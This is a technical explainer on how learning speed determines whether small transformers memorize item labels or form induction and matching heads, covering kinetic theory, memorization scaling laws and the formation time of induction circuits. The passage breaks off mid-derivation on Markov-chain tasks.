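# How learning speed decides between memorization and induction circuits in transformers

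## What are the two solutions, and in what sense do they race?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. After training, the weights stay fixed.

A trained transformer can handle material that was absent from its training data if the input sequence contains the necessary information. For example, a language model that is given three invented words with their translations, and then one of the words again, will usually produce the right translation. This is in-context learning (ICL), in which the model answers from information in the input sequence without any change to its weights. In in-weights learning (IWL), or memorization, the model instead answers from item-specific information that training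 has stored in its weights. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" relies on memorization, since nothing earlier in the sequence supplies the answer.

Suppose that each invented word always has the same translation, and that every training sequence shows the translation before the network has to predict it. The network can then either memorize the translation or copy it from the context. Small transformers trained on such data tend to memorize when there are few items and to copy when there are many, and the switch between the two is abrupt. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) works out a kinetic account for a small transformer, which explains the switch by learning speed. Memorizing takes longer as the number of items grows, while the circuit that copies from the context has its own formation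 time. Whichever first removes most of the prediction error slows the growth of the other.

### The parts of a transformer

Text reaches a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In small experiments a token may be one of ten symbols, or a list of random numbers. The network represents each token as a vector, and every layer adds to that vector. The running total at a given position is the residual stream.

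An attention head carries information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position so far, scores every key by its dot product with the query, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the current position. A head "attends" to a position when the weight there is large. The feedforward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final map turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for each possible answer, and the scores into probabilities.

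The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the training data. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers it. The steps are proportional to the slope, so a weight that barely affects the loss hardly moves, and the idea of a race rests on these differences in speed.

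### Copying the answer or storing it

Take the sequence A B C D A. The last time A occurred, B followed, so B is a good guess for what comes next. A transformer can arrive at B with an induction head, a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies what stands there. The vector at B now also carries a record that A came just before.
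2. At the final A, a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches, so nearly all the attention goes to B.
3. The second head copies B into the residual stream, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and it must raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make a good test because statistics from the training data can't help predict them, while the induction rule works for any tokens.

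The same answer can also come from a link stored in the MLP's weights. If B followed A throughout training, the MLP can learn to turn the vector for A directly into a high score for B. This doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence, so the MLP at the final A would still predict B if the sequence were Z Y X W A.

On the sequence A B C D A, both circuits give B a high probability, which brings the loss close to zero. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so a low loss can come from either circuit or a mixture of the two.

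Researchers can tell the two solutions apart by testing a network on sequences that only one of them can solve. If the context contains a new pair, as in Q R … Q, memorization cannot produce R because the weights store nothing about Q. If A appears without an earlier A B in the context, an induction head has nothing to copy. Accuracy on the first kind of sequence measures ICL, and accuracy on the second measures IWL. A network can in principle do well on both.

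### Items and labels

Nguyen and Reddy studied this with a simple task, adapted from a more complex one by Chan and colleagues. Before training, they generate K items, each a vector of 63 random numbers, and randomly assign each item a fixed label of +1 or −1. A training sequence consists of N pairs of item and label, with N = 100 in the standard setting, followed by a query, which is one of the items just shown without its label. The network must supply the missing label. K is called the task diversity and N the context length. All K items are equally frequent, which matters because skewed frequencies also affect the outcome.

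During training, the model can reach perfect accuracy by reading the context, which always contains a copy of the query, or by memorizing the labels, since K is finite and the labels are fixed. To measure ICL, Nguyen and Reddy generate new items with new labels and arrange them in the same way. To measure IWL, they query a training item that is missing from the context, so its label can't be inferred from the other pairs. Guessing gives 50 per cent on either test. With K far below about 10,000, their transformer passes the IWL test and fails the ICL test. With K far above 10,000, the results are reversed.

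The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP, and one attention layer is enough here because item and label share a token. The head only has to find the copy of the query item and read off the label attached to it. This one-layer equivalent of an induction head is a matching head ("induction circuit" covers both). Nguyen and Reddy describe it with two numbers. One, β, sets how sharply attention favours similar items, and the other, w, sets how strongly the label that the head reads off counts towards the answer. For a query item x, the weight on context item x_j is

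exp(β x_j·x) / Σ_k exp(β x_k·x),

and the head's contribution to the answer is w times the weighted average of the labels. In the idealized case where different items are exactly orthogonal and each has length one, the copy of the query receives the weight e^β / (e^β + N − 1). With 100 pairs and β = 0 that is 1 per cent, no more than any other pair gets, and the head returns little but noise. At β = 5 the copy gets 60 per cent of the attention, and at β = 10 more than 99 per cent. For the matching head, then, learning means growing β and w.

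Memorization needs none of this. The query item reaches the MLP through the residual stream, and the MLP can look up a stored label from that item alone.

### Markov chains

In ordinary text, a word and the word after it are separate tokens. The item-label task leaves out that difficulty, but a task with Markov chains includes it. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely.

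Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, and Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used it in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* to trace the circuits involved. Gibson and colleagues draw K random transition tables over ten states before training and keep them fixed. Each training sequence comes from one of the K chains and is at most 256 states long, and the network predicts the next state at every position. The network practically never sees the same sequence twice, so memorizing here means storing the K tables, and a memorizing network still has to use the context to identify which chain the sequence came from. The line between ICL and IWL is therefore less clean than in the item-label task, and memorization is defined by dependence on chain-specific information in the weights.

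Four idealized predictors cover the main possibilities. Park and colleagues call the two that rely on memorized chains "retrieval" and the two that generalize "inference". Each kind has one version that uses counts of single states and one that uses counts of pairs of neighbouring states.

| Predictor | What it takes from the context | What the weights must hold | Prediction for the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
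| 1-Gen | how often each state has occurred | nothing about particular chains | the overall frequency of each state |
| 2-Gen | how often each state has followed the current one | nothing about particular chains | the frequency of each state after the current one |
| 1-Mem | how often each state has occurred | all K transition tables | an average of the stored tables, weighted by how well each chain fits the state counts |
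| 2-Mem | how often each transition has occurred | all K transition tables | an average of the stored tables, weighted by how well each chain fits the transitions |

Suppose, for example, that the sequence so far contains 200 states, 30 of which are state 7. The current state is 3, which has occurred 20 times before, and state 7 followed it 9 of those times. The 1-Gen predictor ignores the current state and gives state 7 a probability of (30 + 1)/(200 + 10), or about 0.15. The 2-Gen predictor gives it (9 + 1)/(20 + 10), or about 0.33. The added 1 and 10 come from assuming, before any evidence, that all ten states are equally likely.

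The memorizing predictors go about it differently. They compute a probability P(k | sequence) for each stored chain k and then predict

Σ_k P(k | sequence) · T_k(3 → 7),

where T_k(3 → 7) is the stored probability that chain k moves from state 3 to state 7. For 2-Mem, P(k | sequence) is proportional to the product of chain k's probabilities for all the transitions observed so far. For 1-Mem it is proportional to the product of the chain's long-run frequencies for the observed states. If K is small and the sequence long, both settle on the right chain and give its true transition probability. With many chains, 2-Mem is more accurate, because chains with similar state frequencies can have quite different transitions.

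On a new chain, the memorizing predictors do badly because the right table is not among the K they know, while 2-Gen does as well as on any other chain. On the training chains, 2-Mem does best because picking one table out of K takes fewer observations than estimating a whole table from scratch. The training loss is therefore a little more informative here than in the item-label task, since a loss below that of 2-Gen is impossible without memorization. A loss at or above that level doesn't show which solution the network uses, so Gibson and colleagues compare its full output with each of the four predictors, on both training chains and new ones. Park and colleagues also test for pair statistics by shuffling the sequence, which preserves the state counts but destroys the transitions. A large change in the network's predictions then suggests that it uses pair statistics.

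A matching head is no use for 2-Gen because it matches the current A to the earlier A and reads off A again, when the answer is the next token, B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A initially share no information, so a first layer has to connect them. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer network can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that suffices. This result concerns how size must scale, so it does not by itself rule out one layer for ten states. The practical reason for using two layers is that Gibson and colleagues know of no simpler architecture shown experimentally to implement all four predictors.

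With two layers, the induction head produces 2-Gen almost directly. The second head spreads its attention over every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the current state and averages their contents. In the example, it would attend to 20 positions, 9 of them holding state 7, and return 0.45. The gap between 0.45 and 0.33 comes from the prior assumption that all states are equally likely, and it shrinks as the counts grow.

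### Two explanations for a sharp switch

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the term "induction head" to Elhage and colleagues in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They found that induction heads form in a short window early in training in language models with more than one layer, at every size they examined. Most of the models' in-context learning ability appeared in the same window. The evidence that the heads cause this ability was strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models. The study did not vary task diversity.

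Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with random linear maps and permuting the labels. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on more tasks used the examples in the sequence to identify the training task, and those trained on about 8,000 or more learned unseen tasks from examples. When the team repeated training with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts around the switch from memorization to generalization, almost every run ended up clearly memorizing or clearly generalizing.

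Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a similar switch in linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector of coefficients, which the transformer must infer from up to 16 noisy examples. With few training tasks, the network behaved like an estimator that uses the list of training vectors. Past a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, it matched ridge regression, a standard method that does not use the list. Training on more sequences from the same set of tasks moved the network towards the list-based estimator below the threshold and away from it above the threshold. The list-based estimator has the lowest training loss at any number of tasks, so the network's move away from it above the threshold needs explaining.

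A network may learn the general solution because it lacks the capacity to memorize every task, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kirsch and colleagues say that memorizing becomes harder as the number of tasks grows and model capacity stays fixed. Raventós and colleagues call the capacity explanation a natural conjecture. In their experiments, enlarging a small model raised the threshold, as a storage limit would suggest, but widening a larger model did not change it. The networks also did better on new tasks than an estimator with an optimally blurred memory of the training tasks, so imprecise memory alone does not explain what they learned.

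Nguyen and Reddy propose instead that the network has enough capacity to memorize all the items but runs out of time. In their simplified model, the MLP and the matching head each contribute to a label's score, and the contributions are added. The slope of the loss with respect to either contribution equals, in size, the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. At the start of training this probability is about 0.5. Once the MLP has memorized well enough to bring it down to 0.01, the matching head learns about fifty times more slowly than at the start, other things being equal. The same applies in reverse if the head forms first. The circuits race only in the sense that each slows the other's learning by reducing the error they both learn from. They can use separate weights and need not interfere in any other way.

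The capacity and speed hypotheses predict different results when a memorizing circuit trains alone on K items, with K just above the switch. If capacity causes the switch, the circuit should never fit all the items. If speed causes it, the circuit should fit them given enough time, and it should be possible to move the switch by slowing or speeding up one circuit without changing the architecture. Making the network larger is a poor test, because a larger network may also memorize faster.

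Gibson and colleagues report two thresholds in the Markov-chain task. Above the lower threshold, K₁*, the induction head forms first, which they attribute to relative speed. Above the upper threshold, K₂*, memorization never overtakes it, however long training lasts, which they attribute more tentatively to limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, memorization later replaces the induction head, a pattern known as transience.

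## Why does memorization take longer as the number of items grows?

With K items in the training set, each supplies on average 1/K of the training signal, so progress on any single item slows as K grows. How much longer the whole set takes has to be found by experiment and depends on what counts as having memorized it. For explaining which circuit the transformer learns, the useful measure is how much error the memorizing circuit leaves for the matching head to learn from.

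### Adding up the error

Nguyen and Reddy define c₁(t) as the probability that the MLP, working alone, assigns to the wrong label after t training steps, averaged over all K items. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes.

While the matching head's two numbers, w and β, are still small, each grows at a speed proportional to c₁(t)/N, and the rest of each equation depends almost entirely on w and β themselves. A falling c₁ therefore acts on the head like a slowing clock. The head passes through the same stages as before but spends longer in each. How far it has got by step t depends on the sum of c₁ up to then:

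I_K(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁(s) ds.

With the factor of 2, I_K(t) measures training in full-speed steps. If the MLP never learns, c₁ stays at 1/2 and I_K(t) equals t. A hundred steps at c₁ = 0.05 add only 10. The memorization time is I_K(∞), the total over unlimited training. If the head needs more full-speed steps than this, it never forms.

The step at which an MLP reaches perfect recall would be a poor substitute for its memorization time. Suppose one MLP stays at c₁ = 0.5 for 1,000 steps, then drops abruptly to 0. Its memorization time is 1,000. A second MLP drops to 0.05 almost at once but stays there for 20,000 steps before reaching 0. It takes about 20 times as long to reach perfect recall, but its memorization time is 2,000, so the head gets only twice as much training. The time taken to give correct labels a probability of 90 per cent would also mislead, because the second MLP gets there much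 earlier than the first. Accuracy has a similar problem. An MLP that gives every correct label a probability of 0.6 answers every item correctly, but c₁ is 0.4 and the head still learns at 80 per cent of full speed.

I_K(∞) is finite only if the error shrinks fast enough. If c₁ levels off at 0.01, I_K keeps growing by 0.02 per step and eventually reaches whatever value the head needs. Nguyen and Reddy call a network capacity-constrained when I_K grows without bound. A network can meet this definition without lacking storage, because an error that shrinks as 1/t also adds up without bound, even though it approaches zero. Very uneven item frequencies can have the same effect.

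### The measured exponent

Before the head forms, it adds almost nothing to the answer, so in the simplified model the MLP memorizes as if the head were absent. Nguyen and Reddy could therefore measure memorization separately. They trained three-layer MLPs with 512 units per hidden layer on K items and their labels, for K between 500 and 50,000, with the training settings of their transformer. They recorded c₁ throughout and integrated it numerically. Three random seeds gave almost identical curves. For every K in the range, c₁ decayed fast enough for the integral to be finite, and the memorization time followed a power law:

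I_K(∞) ∝ K^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7.

Memorizing ten times as many items therefore takes about five times as long (10^0.7 ≈ 5.0), and the time grows about 25-fold over the full hundredfold range.

That is less than dilution alone would give. In batches of 128, a given item comes up about once every 8 steps when K is 1,000 and once every 78 steps when K is 10,000. If an item's error depended only on how often the MLP had seen it, c₁ would be a function of t/K. Multiplying K by ten would then stretch the error curve in time, and the area under it, by ten, whatever the curve's shape. Dilution alone therefore predicts ν = 1. With ν = 0.7, ten times the items need only about half as many presentations each, so training on some items must somehow speed up learning of others, even though their labels are random.

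Nguyen and Reddy measured this exponent but did not derive it. They know of no deep learning theory that gives the scaling for ordinary MLPs, so there is no theoretical reason to expect an exponent of 0.7 with a different network or optimizer.

### How unrelated items can help one another

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) reports a similar saving in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Attri and Guth gave random labels to subsets of a 50,000-image collection, ranging from one sixteenth of the images to all of them, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of passes was about 35 + 75,000/K, where K is the number of images. Each image therefore had to be shown about 59 times in the smallest set and 36 times in the largest.

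Multiplying by K gives the total number of presentations, aK + b. In this fit, memorization takes about 75,000 presentations whatever the size of the set, plus about 35 per image. Sixteen times as many images take about ten times as long to memorize, but the growth becomes proportional once K is large enough to make the fixed 75,000 negligible. Under a power law with ν = 0.7, the number of presentations per image would keep falling as K grew. Attri and Guth had only five set sizes to fit, so their data are weak evidence about which form holds more widely.

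The value of b was almost the same for random labels, correct labels and images made of random pixels, so the saving doesn't require the images to have anything in common. It does depend on the training procedure. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, the saving for random pixels disappeared in the larger datasets. They don't establish what causes the saving.

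One possible explanation is that networks get better at memorizing with practice. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random binary sequences of 100 bits each. The frequency of each sequence was proportional to 1/rank, so some came up far more often than others. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90 per cent of its bits. Rarer sequences were memorized later in training but needed fewer presentations. The number needed was roughly proportional to rank^−0.7 in 12-layer models and rank^−0.85 in one-layer models. After 40,000 steps, they replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

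These figures imply that the memorization rate rises steeply during training. A sequence that needs rank^−0.7 presentations and appears with frequency 1/rank crosses the threshold at a time t proportional to rank^0.3. The rate summed over training up to that time must be proportional to rank, and therefore to t^(1/0.3), so the rate itself grows as about t^2.3. The same calculation for the one-layer models gives about t^5.7.

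If that acceleration carried over to equally frequent items, memorization time would grow only as K^0.3 or K^0.15. An exponent of 0.7 requires much less acceleration, with a rate that grows as about t^0.4. Practice could therefore easily explain the saving in Nguyen and Reddy's MLP, but nobody has shown that it does. In the transformers, part of the improvement comes from attention heads that learn to give the MLP a distinct summary of each sequence. Neither the separate MLP nor Attri and Guth's networks have attention heads. Their early layers may learn something equally reusable, but that is a guess.

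### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise. If trained long enough, it may begin to reproduce its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies. An image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

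The models produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began copying training images later, after a number of steps proportional to K, the number of images in the set. Dividing training time by K made the copying curves for different training sets coincide, and they began to rise at about 300 steps per image. With 512 images per step, that is roughly 150,000 presentations of each image, compared with the few dozen needed to memorize a random label. The time before copying began was inversely proportional to the network's width.

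Dilution predicts an exponent of 1, but Bonnaire and colleagues reject the idea that their result comes from showing each image less often. They repeated the experiment on sets of 128 to 512 images and used every image at every step, so that after the same number of steps each model had seen each of its images equally often. The time before copying began still grew in proportion to K. They found the same relationship on artificial data with up to 4,096 examples, including when they trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

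The control rules out the number of presentations as the cause. Some dilution remains, because the loss is an average over the training set. Each image contributes 1/K of the gradient at every step, the same share it gets on average with small batches.

Bonnaire and colleagues also derive the linear law for a simplified network with p hidden units whose first layer stays at its random initial values. Learning then splits into independent directions, each of which takes a time proportional to p/λ, where λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that averages over the training images. A few directions carry the broad pattern that all images share, and their speed doesn't depend on K. The others carry the details of particular training images. When p is much larger than K, the slowest of these has λ ≈ v²p/K, where v is a constant that doesn't depend on K, so p cancels and the time is proportional to K.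 No comparable derivation exists for a network like Nguyen and Reddy's MLP, in which every layer learns.

The linear law also holds outside image models. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) compares diffusion transformers with GPT-style models, which predict the next token, and reports exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1 for both.

### Learning facts about people

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the number of people ranged from about 4,000 to 256,000. The model soon learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, before the model began to learn which attributes belonged to which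 person. The length of this plateau grew almost linearly with the number of people.

The plateau ends when memorization becomes visible, so its length is a poor measure of how long the model needs to learn every person. The delay also depends as much on attention as on storage. During the plateau, the model forms the attention circuit that connects a person's name to the attribute it has to predict. Without that circuit, most of the error signal never reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from a trained one, and the plateau disappeared when the patterns came from after the trained model's own plateau.

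Two explanations have been proposed for the delay. The model may be stuck in a flat region of the loss, or it may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The delay's near-linear growth with the number of people has been taken as support for the second explanation, since each person reappears proportionally less often as more people are added.

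### Why the exponents differ

| Work | What the model has to store | When the clock stops | Growth with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | one of two labels per random vector | never; the error is summed over all of training | K^0.7 |
| Attri and Guth | one of ten random labels per image | 95 per cent training accuracy | aK + b |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | whole images | copies appear among the generated images | K |
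| *The two clocks and the innovation window* | training examples of generative models | a memorization score passes a threshold that rises with K | K^1.0 to K^1.1 |
| Zucchet and colleagues | six attributes per person | the loss falls below the no-knowledge level | almost linear |

Different definitions of time are guaranteed to give the same exponent only if a larger K stretches the whole learning curve evenly, so that summed error and the time to reach any threshold grow at the same rate. If a larger K mainly lengthens the tail, in which the last few items remain unlearned, summed error can grow faster than the time to reach a low threshold. Measured times also depend on how accuracy is scored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how long transformers take to memorize random labels, scoring accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, active.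 Scoring the same models with dropout off shortens the measured times by a factor of two to fourteen, with the largest reduction for narrow models. Because this factor varies with model width, it can change an exponent as well as the overall scale.

How quickly learning time grows also depends on the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a task other than memorization, finding the one relevant token in a sequence. In a simplified model, learning time grew with the dimension d of the tokens as about d^0.5. In a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a more realistic version of the task, it grew as d^1.29.

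The kinetic account needs only that memorization time grows with K while the induction circuit's formation time does not, and every measurement here shows memorization time growing. Predicting where the switch occurs also requires the exponent for summed error, measured in the same kind of MLP. An exponent of 1 from a diffusion model can't replace that measurement. In addition, ν does not describe memorization that continues after an induction circuit has formed, when little error is left to drive it. In the Markov-chain task, Gibson and colleagues found that the delay in this later memorization rises ever more steeply as K approaches the upper threshold.

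## What sets the time an induction circuit needs to form?

An untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the context. With N positions, the one that holds the answer supplies about 1/N of the head's output, so the gradient that could sharpen the head's attention is correspondingly weak. Moving away from this near-uniform attention takes up most of the formation time. For small tasks, the time can be derived from equations for how two or three numbers grow, assuming an unlimited supply of items or chains and no possibility of memorization.

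### How the matching head grows

The one-layer case needs only the two numbers that Nguyen and Reddy use to describe a matching head, the sharpness of attention β and the readout strength w. Both start near zero. As long as e^β is far below N, the copy receives a share of about e^β/N of the attention. On average, the head therefore adds w e^β/N to the score of the correct label. The other labels in the context are right as often as wrong, so they cancel on average, but they add noise with a variance of about w²/N. The noise has a cost, because a fall in the correct label's score raises the loss by more than an equal rise lowers it. Put together, these effects give

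loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c₁/N)(w e^β − c₂w²/2).

Here c₁ is again the probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. The factor c₂, which also depends only on the MLP, is about 1/2 before any memorization and approaches 1 as memorization nears completion.

Gradient descent moves w and β down the slope of this loss:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Sharper attention makes the label the head reads more reliable, which raises the gain from increasing w. A larger w in turn raises the gain from sharpening attention, so each speeds up the other's growth. The factor 1/N in both equations reflects dilution by the rest of the context.

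Nguyen and Reddy could not solve the pair exactly, so they use the fact that w is small at first and drop the term c₂w. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives dw/dβ = 1/w, or w dw = dβ. It follows that w²/2 − β keeps its initial value while both numbers grow. If w starts at 0 and β at β₀, then β = β₀ + w²/2 from then on, and a single equation remains:

dw/dt = (c₁/N) e^(β₀) e^(w²/2).

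When memorization is impossible, c₁ stays at 1/2. The time that w needs to grow from 0 to a large value is then

t = 2N e^(−β₀) ∫₀^∞ e^(−w²/2) dw = N√(2π) e^(−β₀).

The integral is half the area under a bell curve, √(π/2), which is where the √(2π) comes from. Nguyen and Reddy integrate over β instead and get the same formula. Solving the two original equations numerically, with c₂ fixed at 1/2, gives a time about a tenth longer, so the dropped term matters little. The theory's unit of time corresponds to training steps only up to an unknown constant, so the theory can predict how formation times compare but not how many steps they take.

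The bell curve also shows how the pace changes as the circuit forms. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, half the formation time has passed when w reaches 0.67 and β reaches 0.23, and by then the copy's share of attention has risen from 1 per cent to less than 1.3 per cent. After 90 per cent of the time, the copy still receives less than 4 per cent of the attention, and the head has raised the average probability of the correct label from 50 per cent to less than 52 per cent. Nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last tenth of the time, so the loss curve looks flat and then drops abruptly, although w and β have been growing all along.

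### Why some seeds take much longer

The initial value β₀ sits in an exponent, so small differences between random seeds have large effects. For a context of 100 pairs the formula gives:

| β₀ | Formation time (theory's units) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 413 |
| 0 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 152 |

The two outer starting points lie equally far from zero, but one adds 162 units to the formation time, compared with starting at zero, while the other cuts only 99. If β₀ is normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, formation times have a long tail of slow seeds. About one seed in six takes longer than 413 units. About one in 44 takes longer than 681, and equally few finish in less than 92.

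The time also depends on the starting value of w. With β₀ = 0, starting at w = 0.5 shortens it from 251 to about 175. Starting at w = −0.5 lengthens it to about 393, because β falls until w rises back to zero.

The tail gets heavier still if β₀ is far below zero, because e^β is then so small that the term c₂w is no longer negligible. After a short rise, w stalls at e^β/c₂, where the harm from the noise balances the gain, and then grows only as fast as β does. The formation time here is proportional to N e^(−2β₀), so lowering β₀ by 1 multiplies it by about 7.4, compared with 2.7 when β₀ is close to zero.

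To test the formula on their full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy generated new items and labels at every training step, so the MLP had nothing to memorize. They defined the formation time as the point when ICL accuracy passed 95 per cent, and trained at least 100 seeds at each context length N. The median time grew linearly with N, as predicted, and the distribution had a long tail at every N. The growth was also linear in a two-layer transformer, trained with at least 29 seeds per context length.

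The linear growth is good evidence for the dilution by 1/N, but the long tail is weaker evidence for the exponential. This is because a full transformer starts from random query and key matrices and has no single β₀, and other sources of variation between seeds could also produce slow runs. The derivation also treats different items as exactly orthogonal, which is only approximately true of random vectors with 63 components. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail once N is large enough for chance similarities to matter, but they don't calculate how large that is.

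### What sends the matching head in the right direction

The head can get stuck if w is negative, because β then falls and attention moves away from the copy. It escapes only because the equation for w contains e^β, which equals 1 when β is zero and so increases w before there is any matching.

This push arises because a head that attends evenly returns the average of all the labels in the context, including the query's own. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query's label has a 55 per cent chance of being +1. The average is therefore a weak but useful clue, and gradient descent makes w positive because this lets the model use it. A positive w then makes β grow.

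The clue disappears if every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind. The head's contribution to the loss becomes −(c₁/N) w(e^β − 1), whose gradient is zero when w and β are both zero. Near that point, w changes at a rate proportional to β, and β at a rate proportional to w. If their sum starts positive, both rise and the matching head forms. If it starts negative, both fall, so the head attends less to the copy and the negative w flips the sign of its output.

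This move in the wrong direction does produce a slightly useful rule. Without the query's own label, the remaining 99 labels include one more of the opposite label than of the correct one, so reversing the sign of their average gives the correct answer. But the average is so close to zero that, by the model's formula, w would have to reach about −450 to give the correct label a probability of 99 per cent.

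Nguyen and Reddy trained their transformer on contexts balanced in this way, with about 20 seeds at each task diversity. They counted a seed as successful if its final ICL accuracy exceeded 75 per cent. Far fewer seeds succeeded than with ordinary random labels. Even at K = 31,336, about three times the usual switching point, many seeds never acquired ICL, and some stalled at intermediate accuracy.

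Because K was finite, a training run could fail in two ways. It could move in the wrong direction, or it could leave the flat region so slowly that the model memorized first. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, although slowness alone wouldn't obviously produce the intermediate levels. Either way, a statistical accident unrelated to matching makes the head form reliably.

### Several parts before the loss drops

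An induction head needs more parts when item and label are separate tokens. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how these parts develop in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each sequence contained two labeled images, followed by a query from one of their two classes. The labels were drawn at random from a set of five for each sequence, so no image had a fixed label.

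The network first learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the context. This made it 50 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as the induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out what the sudden rise depended on. They held selected activations at chosen values throughout training and watched how the rest of the circuit developed. Earlier studies had mostly examined snapshots of networks during or after training, which can reveal that two changes coincide but not that one causes the other. Singh and colleagues identified three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly, and they propose that the interaction between these parts produces the sudden drop in loss. One part copies the label to the output. Most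 earlier work had concentrated on how the circuit finds the right position and assumed that the copying was easy.

They also found that several heads in the second layer became induction heads and their contributions added up. When they trained the network with only one of these heads active, it still learned the task, but later and more slowly. So formation time depends on how many heads are available, whereas the derivations for toy tasks use one head per layer.

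### Markov chains: a long drift and a cliff

Gibson and colleagues derive the formation time of an induction head on Markov chains. They strip the two-layer transformer down to a model whose prediction is a weighted mixture of four distributions:

- the current state, as a guess that it will repeat;
- the states that the first-layer head attends to from the current position;
- the states that the second-layer head attends to;
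- the records that the first-layer head has left at the positions where the second-layer head attends.

At the start, both heads attend evenly, and three of the four distributions in the mixture reduce to the overall frequency of each state. The first distribution predicts that the current state will repeat. That is a poor guess on average, so training soon removes it from the mixture, leaving the other three with a weight of about one third each. The network then predicts from single-state frequencies alone, which is the 1-Gen solution, and its loss stays on a plateau.

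Two numbers have to grow before it can leave. The previous-token strength δ is the extra score that the first-layer head gives to the position just before. The matching strength β is the extra score that the second-layer head gives to positions whose record matches the current state. At position i, the previous state receives a share

e^δ/(e^δ + i − 1)

of the first head's attention. In a finished induction head, δ and β are both large, and the states that the second-layer head attends to have all the weight in the mixture.

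In practice the network consistently forms an induction head, although a rough calculation predicts that some runs should not. Raising β or δ alone seems to help little, because clear records of the previous state are of little use while the second head attends evenly, and matching is of little use while the records are blurred averages of everything so far. The rough calculation replaces sums over the sequence with their long-run averages and gives only a term proportional to β × δ. The starting point would then be a saddle, where making both numbers negative lowers the loss just as making both positive does, so some runs should make both negative.

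Two small effects that the rough calculation leaves out explain this. The push on δ arises because chains are slightly more likely than chance to be in the same state two steps apart. With ten states, the average probability of returning after two steps is 10.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the states were unrelated. The whole excess comes from states with a high probability of following themselves. Because of this excess, the state just before the current one is a slightly better guess for the next state than a typical state from the context. The resulting slope is F₁/(3N), where F₁ = 9/110, or about 0.08. The push acts through the direct route from the first-layer head to the output, which the finished induction head doesn't use.

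The push on β depends on the blurred records. Suppose that state 7 often follows the current state, 3. At a position i that holds a 7, the untrained first head's record is an average of all the states so far, so the previous state contributes a share of 1/i. Since that state is often a 3, records at the 7s contain slightly more 3s than records elsewhere. A second head that attends more to records with many 3s will therefore attend slightly more to the 7s, which are the right states to predict. Each position adds only about 1/i, but the sum over all positions is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly the natural logarithm log N. The slope is I log N/(3N), where I measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one. I is positive for every chain with such a dependence, so the push on β has the right sign for all of them.

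Near the plateau, the two numbers therefore grow as

dβ/dt ≈ I log N/(3N)

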